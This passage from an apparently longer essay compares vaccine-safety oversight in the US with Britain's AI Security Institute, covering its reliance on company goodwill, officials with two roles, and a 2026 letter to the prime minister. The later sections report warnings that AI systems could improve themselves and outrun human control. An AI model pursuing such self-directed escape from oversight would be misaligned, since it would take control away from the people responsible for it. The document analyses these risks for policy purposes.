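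American law mixes the two aims as well. The Institute of Medicine's *Priorities for the National Vaccine Plan* (2010) traces the present safety system to a 1986 act, which Congress passed when people were worried about both the safety of some childhood vaccines and the survival of the companies that made them. The act compensated people injured by vaccines, protected manufacturers from most lawsuits and required doctors to report certain reactions.

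### How the monitoring works

Trials before approval are usually too small to find very rare harms. If 15,000 people in a trial receive a vaccine that injures one person in 100,000, there is only a 14% chance of seeing a case. Agencies therefore have to keep looking for harms after millions of people have had the vaccine.

Safety monitoring starts with spontaneous reports. Since 1990 the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses vaccines, have run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. Anyone can report an illness that followed a vaccination, without showing that the vaccine caused it. This is cheap and quick, and it can pick up a problem that nobody thought to look for. But some illnesses follow vaccination by coincidence. If 12 in 100,000 people develop a disease each year and 10 million people get a vaccine, about 138 of them will develop the disease within six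 weeks even if the vaccine is harmless (10 million × 12/100,000 × 6/52). People who don't know to expect that many cases may find a list of 138 patients alarming.

Linked medical records help researchers distinguish harm caused by a vaccine from coincidence. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, also founded in 1990, connects vaccination records from several large health-care organisations to their patients' diagnoses, so researchers can also count the people who stayed well. One method compares the same people at different times after vaccination, so differences in wealth or general health between people can't explain the result. If patients have 30 cases of a disease in the first six weeks and 10 in the next six, the vaccine probably caused about 20 of the early cases.

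In 1998 the US approved a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By July 1999 the reporting system had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage. The CDC, which had recommended the vaccine only months earlier, told doctors to stop giving it during an investigation, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later estimates put the risk at roughly one in 10,000 infants. Governments in poorer countries were then reluctant to use a vaccine that Americans had rejected, although rotavirus was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year, most of them in those countries.

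### Swine flu, 1976

None of this existed in February 1976, when a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new strain of swine flu. The CDC's director, David Sencer, feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and recommended vaccinating the whole country. President Ford announced the programme in March. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached about 45 million people within ten weeks.

In November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a recently vaccinated patient had Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, sometimes causing temporary paralysis or, less often, death. State officials told the CDC, which found more cases after asking other states to look. On 16 December the government suspended the programme, before it had proof that the vaccine was responsible.

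The epidemiologist Lawrence Schonberger and colleagues published the full count in 1979. Between October and January, 1,098 Americans had developed the syndrome, and 532 of them had received the vaccine beforehand. At the ordinary rate of about 1.5 cases per 100,000 people a year, roughly 130 of the 45 million vaccinated people would have fallen ill in any ten weeks without the vaccine. Subtracting these from the 532 leaves about 400 extra cases, or just under one for every 100,000 vaccinations, which agrees with the published estimate.

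Sencer's agency had proposed the programme, so the announcement went against its own interests, yet the agency made it within weeks of the first report. MAFF, by contrast, took 17 months to tell the chief medical officer about BSE. The new administration removed Sencer from his post early in 1977. He had made mistakes, including pressing for mass vaccination before anyone knew whether the virus would spread, but his dismissal was unlikely to encourage officials elsewhere to report bad news.

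The decision was also easier because the virus never spread beyond Fort Dix, so people lost nothing by going without the vaccine. In a severe epidemic, a risk of one in 100,000 would have been small compared with the danger of the flu, and the CDC would have had to report the harm while still urging people to get vaccinated.

### The proposal for an independent board

These two cases show that a promoting body can report harms promptly, but not that it always will. *Enhancing public confidence in vaccines through independent oversight of postlicensure vaccine safety* (Salmon, Moulton and Halsey, 2004) proposed moving safety investigations away from the people who manage the vaccination programme. A National Vaccine Safety Board, modelled on the independent board that investigates transport accidents, would oversee studies of vaccines already in use and draw on the resources of government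 agencies, universities and companies. It would estimate risks, while the CDC would continue to decide which vaccines to recommend. The EU had just divided responsibility for food in much the same way.

Roger Bernier of the CDC and Karen Midthun of the FDA replied in the same issue of the journal with *Getting the science right and doing the right science in vaccine safety* (2004). They argued that the existing system brought together people who needed to talk to each other, had substantial safeguards against conflicts of interest and produced sound decisions. Their assurance about the safeguards deserves less weight because they were defending their own employers, but their point about contact between specialists does not depend on trusting them. For example, a safety researcher needs to know quickly if a programme has changed the age at which children get a vaccine, because some illnesses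 become more common at that age with or without the vaccine.

A new board would also be expensive and hard to staff. It would need its own employees and access to the medical records the CDC uses, so it would either duplicate the CDC's work or rely on the CDC to do it. Few people know enough to run vaccine safety studies, and many of them have worked for the agencies or the manufacturers. Parents might also take the creation of a board as a sign that something was wrong. That became more likely as opponents of vaccines adopted the idea. In 2007 two members of Congress, Dave Weldon and Carolyn Maloney, proposed moving safety research out of the CDC, and Weldon had long suggested that vaccines might cause autism. But parents who already distrust the CDC may find its refusal to give up the work more worrying than a new board.

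The CDC made a smaller change in 2005, when it moved its vaccine safety office out of the national immunisation programme and placed it under the agency's chief science officer. Safety researchers no longer reported to the managers responsible for getting children vaccinated, but both groups still answered to the same director. The move reduced one pressure on the researchers at little cost, but a parent who thought of the CDC as a single organisation would have seen no difference.

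A dispute over early results showed why visible independence mattered. CDC researchers used the Datalink to study thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, and their first analyses suggested links with some developmental problems. They discussed the findings with officials and vaccine makers at a closed meeting, and the version they published in 2003 found no consistent pattern. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then an environmental lawyer, presented the meeting as a cover-up in a 2005 article, which the magazine *Salon* later withdrew. The results had changed for ordinary scientific reasons, but outsiders had to rely on the CDC's assurance that this was so.

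The Institute of Medicine's *Vaccine Safety Research, Data Access, and Public Trust* (2005) recommended an independent committee to deal with this kind of suspicion. The committee would review proposed studies, watch for changes to the agreed methods and advise on when to release preliminary findings. It would be much cheaper than a new board because the CDC would still do the research, and sceptics could ask it, rather than the CDC, whether researchers had changed a method to get rid of an unwelcome result.

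The government came closest to the idea in 2009, during the swine flu pandemic. An advisory group on vaccine safety recommended collecting the ordinary rates of various illnesses in advance and setting up a "transparent and independent review" of the safety data as it came in, according to slides by Salmon (2017). The group gave this advice after a single closed meeting. A panel of outside experts then followed the results throughout the campaign. Researchers later estimated about 1.6 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome per million vaccinations, roughly a sixth of the risk in 1976. This time the virus was spreading, so officials could report the harm and still recommend the vaccine.

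### Openness, uptake and trust

Officials who withhold a side effect usually do so because they expect disclosure to make people less willing to be vaccinated. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested this expectation in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* with more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. The samples were representative of each country, and the researchers registered their plan beforehand, which prevents them from choosing a flattering analysis after seeing the results.

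Some participants read vague messages about a COVID-19 vaccine, and others read open ones that disclosed either its good features or its bad ones. The officials' fear was partly justified, since open bad news could make people less willing to take the vaccine, but it also increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take the vaccine, and it lowered trust and made them more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. Good news poses no such dilemma, because an authority that wants people to accept a vaccine has every reason to publish the details.

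So openness about harms can reduce uptake now and raise trust later, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the size of each effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosing a side effect lowers uptake by 4 percentage points in the current campaign, while hiding it and being found out lowers uptake by 20 points in the next. If vaccinations in the two campaigns are equally valuable, officials should disclose the side effect whenever the chance of discovery is above 20% (4 divided by 20). At the height of an epidemic, when a vaccination may save three times as many lives as one later, that threshold rises to 60%. The chance of discovery is usually high for vaccines, because doctors, manufacturers and foreign regulators see the same injuries. The calculation also assumes that silence protects uptake, but the Danish and American results give little reason to expect this if officials offer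 vague reassurance instead of disclosing the harm.

Petersen and colleagues measured trust immediately after people read a message. Two other experiments later gave participants worse news. In the first, British participants read either a confident or an uncertain announcement about a hypothetical vaccine, and then information that contradicted it. Those who had read the confident announcement lost more trust and became less willing to have the vaccine. The second, with 2,165 people in December 2020, found that giving a range for a vaccine's safety and effectiveness, instead of a single figure, did not deter people. When the outcome was poor but still within the range, people who had seen the range lost less confidence than those who had seen a single figure.

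Two-sided messages, which give benefits and harms together, also seem to reduce trust very little. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment from April 2021 in which British adults rated either a persuasive message about COVID-19 vaccines or a balanced account of the evidence. People found the balanced message no less trustworthy, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy, according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Persuasion is least likely to reach this second group. A second experiment, on nuclear power, gave similar results.

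The evidence from people who refused a vaccine is weaker. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand and 61% said important information was missing. But people are not always good judges of why they changed their minds. The same participants rated two sample messages as equally trustworthy, although one was fully open and the other gave only the benefit, in its most flattering form. Readers can't penalise an omission they don't notice, which may be why the experiments find larger effects when the news later gets worse.

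### When a health department doubts vaccines

All of these studies examined openness about real harms or real uncertainty. Events in the United States since 2025 show what happens when official warnings go beyond the evidence.

Kennedy became health secretary in February 2025. That June he dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the outside experts who advise the CDC on which vaccines to recommend, and chose replacements. He said the old panel had conflicts of interest and that public confidence could be restored only by replacing every member. Salmon and colleagues had made a similar argument, but they proposed a body that the health department's leaders would not control. In August the White House dismissed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, after less than a month in the job. Monarez told senators that Kennedy had demanded she agree in advance to approve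 whatever the new panel recommended, which Kennedy denied.

The CDC's website had long stated that vaccines do not cause autism. In November 2025 the agency rewrote the page to say that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause it. No study can rule out every possible effect, but studies can limit how large an undetected effect could be. A Danish study of 657,461 children, published in 2019, found that autism was 7% rarer among those who had received the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, with a margin of error from 15% rarer to 2% more common. Any harmful effect large enough to explain the growth in autism diagnoses would have been obvious. Research on some other infant vaccines is thinner, so the CDC's new sentence was not literally false, but it did not tell readers how much evidence there was against a link. A MAFF official had written much the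 same about BSE in 1988, but hardly any research had been done then.

The new panel soon voted to stop recommending that all babies receive a hepatitis B vaccine at birth. In January 2026, during a major measles outbreak, the CDC reduced its routine childhood recommendations (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee*, 2026). The number of vaccines on the schedule fell from 17 to 11, according to History of Vaccines. On 16 March, federal judge Brian Murphy suspended that cut and blocked Kennedy's appointments to the panel.

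President Trump responded on 10 August with an executive order on childhood vaccines that called for splitting the MMR vaccine into three separate shots. He and Kennedy also asserted a link between vaccines and autism without giving evidence, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Doctors push back on Trump executive order to change childhood vaccine schedule* (2026). The order could not change the childhood vaccine schedule by itself, because only the CDC's director can do that, and only after the advisory panel has held an open meeting (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2026).

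Robert Böhm, a psychologist at the University of Vienna, and colleagues tested the CDC's new autism wording on nearly 3,000 Americans. One group read the earlier text, another read the new one, and a third served as a comparison. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports that those who read the new text considered vaccines riskier and were less willing to have one. They also trusted the health authority behind the text less and were more open to conspiracy theories. The effect was similar across political views, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*.

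Petersen and colleagues had found that openly reporting bad news raised trust, but here a warning lowered it. This is probably because the Danes and Americans in 2020 were reading about a new vaccine whose drawbacks nobody had yet tried to hide, while in the later experiment a familiar agency raised doubts about a question that scientists had studied for 25 years. The comparison is imperfect, since the experiments also differed in date, vaccine and wording. Böhm's team still recommended that agencies admit uncertainty, but in proportion to the whole body of evidence. They also recommended that agencies document changes to their messages openly and test new wording before publishing it.

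The effect of a warning also depends on who gives it. Under earlier directors, a CDC warning about a vaccine went against the agency's interest in promoting vaccines. Kennedy is a well-known critic of vaccines, so listeners expect him to warn whether or not there is a danger. Suppose they think his department would warn about 90% of serious dangers and 60% of harmless vaccines. Its warning should then raise their belief in a serious danger only from 20% to 27%, much less than a reluctant promoter's warning would. His reassurances have become unusually informative, because few people could suspect him of offering them out of enthusiasm for vaccines. During a measles outbreak in Texas in April 2025, for example, he wrote that the MMR vaccine was the most effective way to stop the disease spreading.

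### Who stopped believing the CDC

Trust in the CDC fell after the changes, as we would expect if warnings without evidence reduce an agency's credibility. Researchers at Harvard and the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, asked Americans in March 2025 whether they trusted the recommendations of various health agencies, and asked a new sample of 2,205 adults the same question a year later. Between the two polls, Kennedy replaced the advisers and the CDC cut its schedule.

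| Who was asked about which agency | Trust in 2025 | Trust in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults, CDC | 77% | 50% |
| Democrats, CDC | 92% | 34% |
| Independents, CDC | 77% | 47% |
| Republicans, CDC | 63% | 67% |
| All adults, state health department | 80% | 66% |
| All adults, local health department | 82% | 70% |

These figures come from *One Year In* (2026), by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation. Trust in the CDC had stayed between 74% and 78% in four earlier polls, so the fall was not part of a longer decline. Trust in state health departments fell by about half as much, so a general loss of faith in health officials does not fully explain the CDC's fall. The CDC may also have caused some of the smaller fall, if people who stopped believing it became warier of other health agencies.

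Partisanship explains part of the change. Many Democrats would have trusted the CDC less under President Trump whatever it said about vaccines, and Republicans would have trusted it slightly more. The 30-point fall among independents is harder to explain this way. In the same poll, 68% thought the personal beliefs of the agencies' leaders had influenced recommendations too much, which may help explain the loss of trust. That concern is closer to a suspicion of knowledge bias than of reporting bias.

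Gallup has asked a different question since 2003, about how good a job the CDC does. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) compares the answers by party. The share of Republicans calling the agency's work excellent or good fell 54 points, from 70% in 2019 to 16% in 2021, while the agency was urging people to wear masks and get vaccinated. Among Democrats, it fell 45 points, from 65% in 2024 to 20% in 2026. The first fall followed promotion and the second followed warnings, but neither cleanly measures the effect of a message. The first also coincided with lockdowns and school closures, and the second with dismissals and budget cuts. Only about 600 people answered the question in 2026, so each party's figure could be wrong by several points.

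Kennedy won back some Republican support for the CDC, whose rating among Republicans rose from 19% in 2024 to 32% in 2026. His supporters could argue that the agency had already lost the trust of half the country and needed a sceptic in charge to regain it. But the Republican rating was still less than half its 2019 level, and the gain was far smaller than the loss among Democrats. Overall, 26% of Americans now rate the CDC's work as excellent or good, the lowest share on record.

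Trust in the CDC on vaccines in particular shows less recovery. In January 2026 KFF (2026), a health research organisation, found that fewer than half of Americans trusted the CDC for vaccine information. Trust among Democrats had fallen from 64% to 55% in a few months, according to KFF's news release, while trust among Republicans stayed at about 40%. Audacy's *Trust in the CDC is at its lowest in 5 years* gives the overall figures as 63% for September 2023 and 50% for September 2025. On this measure, the CDC's new doubts about vaccines had reduced trust among Democrats without raising it among Republicans. Many Republicans may have taken the doubts as confirmation that the CDC's earlier advice was wrong, which would give them no reason to trust the agency more.

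The public has mostly not adopted the official doubts either. The share of Americans who call childhood vaccines "very safe" fell from 63% to 57% between the two Harvard polls, a much smaller drop than in trust, and 77% still wanted schools to require vaccination. KFF (2026) found in October that supporters of both parties had high confidence in long-standing childhood vaccines. But about half of parents believed that spacing vaccines out was healthier, though there is no good evidence for this. People may be more receptive to an unfounded warning when following it means a compromise that seems cautious than when it means giving up a vaccine they know.

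### Protection from politicians who doubt the evidence

The 2004 and 2005 proposals were meant to protect safety researchers from people who were too keen on vaccines. They would have given less protection against a secretary who distrusted vaccines, unless the law also protected the researchers' jobs and the process for appointing them. If a secretary could dismiss the members of a separate safety board, the board would have been even easier to take over than the CDC, because it would have been small and all its statements would have been about harm.

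Legal procedure gave more protection than the way the agencies were organised. The schedule can change only after an open meeting of the advisory panel, and opponents could enforce that rule in court. In *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), KFF expected the August order to have little immediate effect for this reason, and because many states had stopped following federal advice. Some now rely on outside experts or older versions of the schedule. Most have Democratic governors, but five have Republican ones, according to KFF's *The Court's Opening Shot on Federal Vaccine Policy Changes*. Independent sources of advice limit the damage that one captured agency can do, though a parent who moves between states may now get different advice for the same child.

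Protection of this kind can also stop a panel from doing useful work. On 6 October 2026, a government lawyer told an appeals court that the order blocking Kennedy's appointments had left the panel unable to meet (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). A panel that can't meet can't endorse a bad recommendation, but it also can't recommend a good new vaccine or respond to a newly discovered harm. The judges also had doubts about the order, and one could not tell what legal authority it rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

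Agency independence can also be criticised as undemocratic. Voters elected a president who promised to give Kennedy influence over health, and an agency that no elected official can redirect might also ignore justified complaints, as MAFF's critics would point out. But a minister can order a new study, publish a disagreement with the experts or reject their advice, and take responsibility for doing so, without rewriting their assessment of the evidence. Britain's Food Standards Agency has the power to publish its own advice, but CDC scientists had no such power when their superiors changed the page on autism.

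## Britain: an AI testing institute inside a government seeking AI growth

Britain's AI Security Institute looks for dangers in advanced AI systems, but it is part of a government that wants hospitals, firms and public offices to use AI. Britain has no AI equivalent of the Food Standards Agency. Ministers can tell the institute what to test, AI companies can refuse to let it test their models, and no statute protects its right to publish. Still, in November 2026 the institute wrote a bleak letter to the prime minister, who asked for its publication the next day.

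### From a safety summit to a growth plan

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute in November 2023, at the time of its AI summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, its job was to build up evidence on the risks of advanced AI, so that Britain and the world would not be "caught off guard". Ministers and foreign governments could then base their policies on that evidence.

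Labour came to power in 2024 and in January 2025 adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The plan, written by the investor Matt Clifford, introduced the AI Growth Zones. A month later the science secretary, Peter Kyle, told a security conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government promised that the institute would help "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy".

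In the same press release, the government announced an agreement with the AI company Anthropic on using AI to improve public services and help the economy grow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company looked forward to exploring how its assistant, Claude, could help government agencies, and would keep working with the institute on testing. The government was telling the public in one document that it would examine a company's models for dangers and that it hoped to use them.

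Kyle (2025) saw no conflict between testing AI and seeking growth from it. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, he argued that none of the prosperity in the action plan was possible unless the government could reduce AI's risks. This is a good reason for honest testing, since a tester that never found anything wrong would soon stop reassuring people. But if ministers value an institute for raising uptake, they may see an accurate report that lowers uptake as a failure.

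Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. But the press release ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. In a letter to a committee of MPs, Kyle (2025) said that the science department was addressing bias in other ways, including through work meant to ensure that the economy adopted AI safely. A hospital manager choosing a diagnostic tool may care more about whether it works equally well for all patients than about whether it could help someone build a weapon. For information about bias, the manager would have to rely on a programme whose purpose was adoption.

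In the same letter, Kyle wrote that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere in the world. The order was sensible, but the same authority presumably lets a minister leave some tests undone, as the farm ministry did over BSE.

AI Now (2025), a research group critical of the large technology companies, took the institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of advanced AI. It warned that such systems have security weaknesses themselves. If the government is turning that way, the institute's partners would be among the customers for the systems it tests.

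### Testing by permission

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it depends on companies' goodwill. This worked fairly well for almost three years. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and opposition MPs questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about it (the investment firm AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI launched three more models between them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarises a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from the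 institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior American official said this was the policy for every new frontier (most advanced) model. The institute got its access back after 17 days.

By then the models were already on sale. The institute could have studied the public versions like any other customer, but a warning after launch would have come too late for the company to fix a problem before criminals found it.

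Voluntary access also gives the institute's staff a reason to soften their findings, even if no company ever threatens them, because a company could respond to a harsh report by withholding early access to its next model. There is no sign that they have softened any findings, and they published an account of their own testing accident, but readers can't tell whether cautious staff have left something out of a report.

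This pressure is weakest for open-weight models, which developers cannot withdraw once released. The institute did not need permission from the Chinese developers of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro to compare those models with closed ones. It may therefore report more frankly on open-weight models than on closed American ones, which could skew comparisons between the two.

Relying on companies' goodwill also has advantages. A company may show a trusted partner its unfinished models and explain its worries about them, but give an inspector with legal powers only what the law requires. The Atomic Energy Commission's general manager had a similar worry about publishing experts' reports. The institute learns some things by being close to the companies, but gives up some of its freedom to report what it learns.

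### People and offices with two roles

Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the prime minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer. When she stepped back for personal reasons, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building the institute and for "establishing AI Growth Zones across the UK", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

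This arrangement gave the prime minister an adviser who knew the test results first-hand. The scientists who studied BSE had no such access to the prime minister. But it also made the institute's technical head partly responsible for a growth policy. An outsider might suspect her of knowledge bias, since someone who spends half the week planning data centres may come to see AI mainly as an opportunity. Leung is now the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. The prime minister has not yet named a new AI adviser, and could end the overlap by choosing someone from outside the institute.

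Narayan also speaks for both aims. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) hoped for machines that would make British businesses more productive and said the government was equally determined to confront AI's risks. Narayan attends cabinet and holds posts in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

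It is hard to tell which department now houses the institute, which makes it harder to allow for that department's interests. The institute used to belong to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government abolished in 2026, and at the end of November the institute's website still placed it there. The Cabinet Office is the more likely home, because it announced Leung's new post and Narayan's official letters come from there. But it could also be the business department, since the MPs who scrutinise that department have led the questioning of the institute.

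Two former officials have taken roles at Anthropic. Clifford, who had also been an AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role there while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to Narayan, published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). Sunak has become a senior adviser to the company, and the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* describes him as the driving force behind the 2023 summit. Neither man works for the institute, but its officials who would like a similar job one day have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models they test.

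Parliament could act as a check on all this, though the institute was slow to make itself available. In a letter to its director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September, Byrne complained that the institute had left a July request from MPs unconfirmed for almost two months (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). The institute had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. It appeared on 13 October, on a panel with senior government officials, after MPs had heard from people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The delay may have been just poor administration at a busy time.

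### The letter of 29 November

In the last week of November 2026, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take services offline. On Saturday 28 November, Burnham spoke to Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, about the pace of AI progress. The institute's letter to Burnham is dated 29 November. On Monday he asked the institute to publish it, and that afternoon he answered questions from the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other Commons committees.

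De Zoete signed the four-page letter with Nate Burnikell, the institute's director of research (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Its main subject was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people taking part. They wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" (The Straits Times (2026), *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Outsiders can check some of the letter's claims much more easily than others.

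| What de Zoete and Burnikell wrote | How firmly they put it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone once doubled every eight months, and by February every five months or less | As a measurement | Other testers with access to the models |
| Companies use AI to build their next models, and this is speeding up development | As something for which there is evidence | Mainly the companies |
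| Current safety techniques have significant limitations | As a fact | Researchers inside and outside companies |
| These techniques may not be adequate for much more capable systems | As a lack of reliable evidence that they will be | Nobody until such systems exist |
| AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to control them | As a belief, "though remain highly uncertain" | Nobody in advance |

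The change in doubling time makes a large difference. If a model can manage a one-hour task today, doubling every eight months would bring it to 8-hour tasks after two years, while doubling every five months would bring it to tasks of about 28 hours. The strongest models released since February have improved faster still, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026).

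The sentence about a lack of reliable evidence may recall the CDC's new wording on vaccines and autism, but de Zoete and Burnikell were not leaving out contrary research, because nobody can test a safety technique on systems that don't exist yet. Besides noting the missing evidence, they reported that the techniques already have significant limitations on current systems.

They ended by warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way" (quoted by Self (2026), in *Burnham*). This is a serious argument for acting early, as BSE's long incubation period illustrates. That delay also makes the warning difficult to test, since a year without visible trouble would not count against it. The doubling times are more useful for judging the institute's record, because they could turn out to be wrong within months.

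### What the prime minister did with it

Burnham read the institute's main conclusion to MPs, including its caveat about high uncertainty, whereas ministers had usually left out the caveat when they quoted Southwood's report on BSE. But Burnham's own wording was firmer than the letter's. He said the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", while his advisers had written only about what could happen. He also told the committee that it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist.

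Most of the measures Burnham announced were international. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Under its principles, people would be able to step in when an AI system goes wrong, developers would report incidents quickly, independent experts would check how developers manage risks, and AI would be kept from people who would misuse it. The institute will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting.

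At home Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Prime Minister's Office says its purpose is "to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". Combining the two aims is reasonable for risk management, but the institute's testers may start to write what they expect the committee to accept, as Southwood's working party did over cattle brains. The government could reduce this danger by publishing the institute's assessments before the committee meets, but has not said it will.

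Politicians were also encouraging the same people to use AI. Twelve days before Burnham's warning, the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain "must diffuse AI throughout our economy and society", and that this would not happen unless people trusted it. Burnham also said that AI could transform healthcare, create good jobs and drive growth. Two days after Burnham's warning, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of attacks like the one on the pensions department (Barker, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026).

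These messages are compatible. A clinic can sensibly use an existing AI tool to write up notes while governments worry about systems that might one day build their own successors. But Burnham's office did not explain which kinds of AI people could keep using without concern, and a worried parent might reasonably have wanted to know. Narayan's advice was more practical because it told people what to do about one danger, and having a second account is little trouble if the danger never occurs.

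### Two ways to read the warning

Burnham's warning went partly against his own interests. His government wants AI investment, and talk of losing control could frighten investors and customers. The letter also helped the government's critics. About two months earlier Narayan had declined to promise a new law, and now the government's own testers had written that nobody could show that safety techniques would keep up. It would have been politically easier for Burnham to leave the letter unpublished.

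Even so, Burnham asked very little of anyone in Britain. The plans were mostly talks, standards and reviews, with a request that companies be open. American companies own most of the leading models, so any future limits would mostly burden companies abroad. If Burnham had advised hospitals to stop buying AI tools, he would have damaged his own adoption policy, so listeners would have had better reason to infer a serious danger.

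The warning also served several of the government's other aims. The letter supported a policy Burnham had already announced at Labour's autumn conference, where he promised to put AI "centre stage" at the G20 and to seek a new global code. Blaming AI for the attack on the pensions department was also convenient, because ministers look less negligent if a new kind of weapon beat their defences than if ordinary criminals did. Burnham blamed AI on the basis of the attack's "speed and nature", before the investigation had finished. In his favour, he also ordered a review of every department's defences, which may produce embarrassing results.

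He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the rise could come from victims and investigators looking harder for signs of AI, and readers can't judge how much from a comparison without the underlying numbers.

The institute had something to gain as well. It had just learned how easily it could lose access to American models, and the G20 plans gave it a new role writing international standards. But the recent Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of public services before the letter, so the institute did not need an alarming letter to win that money. Its measurements also came before Burnham's G20 plans, since it reported the five-month doubling in May and he took office in July. The government had already raised the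 alarm in April, when the science secretary and a security minister told business leaders that AI models were learning to find weaknesses in computer systems, work that used to require rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*).

A listener should be careful about counting the prime minister, the institute and the heads of the AI companies as three independent sources, because Burnham relied on the other two, and the institute relies on the companies for much of what it knows about how they build new models. The chief medical officer's assurance about beef in 1990 had the same weakness. The Bank of England, which also raised concerns about frontier AI that November, is a more independent source, at least on the dangers to banks.

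Prime ministers also choose which of the institute's letters the public sees. Suppose listeners start with a 20% belief that a danger is serious, and that the institute would send an alarming letter in 80% of serious cases and 10% of others. A published letter should raise their belief to 67%, even if prime ministers publish only half of such letters, as long as their reasons have nothing to do with how serious the danger is. But selective publication makes the absence of a letter less informative. If prime ministers published every alarming letter, a period without one would lower the belief to 5%, but if they publish half, it falls only to 14%. Burnham's choice of when to publish did not weaken this warning, but the public can take little comfort from months without a letter.

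The institute's letter therefore deserves more weight than Burnham's speech. The people who wrote it had done the tests, distinguished what they had measured from what they feared, and had less at stake. The speech drew political attention but added hardly any evidence.

### The law that never came

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models (Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). Soon after the election, Kyle told technology executives that a bill would deal with large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The bill would also have made the institute an arm's-length body, a public organisation run at some distance from ministers, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. The government never introduced it. When a member of the House of Lords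 asked in October 2025 about binding regulatory functions for the institute, Lloyd replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025).

The incidents of 2026 revived the question. In September, Parliament's human rights committee called for an AI safety law and a new oversight body "with teeth" that would cover the whole supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). In November, the business committee listed ten gaps in British law. The missing provisions included legal powers to obtain models and to stop dangerous activity, compulsory incident reporting, and protection for whistleblowers.

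Narayan's replies have varied. Narayan (2026) wrote to the business committee's chair on 23 September, keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the Labour conference, the minister refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and on 12 October promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

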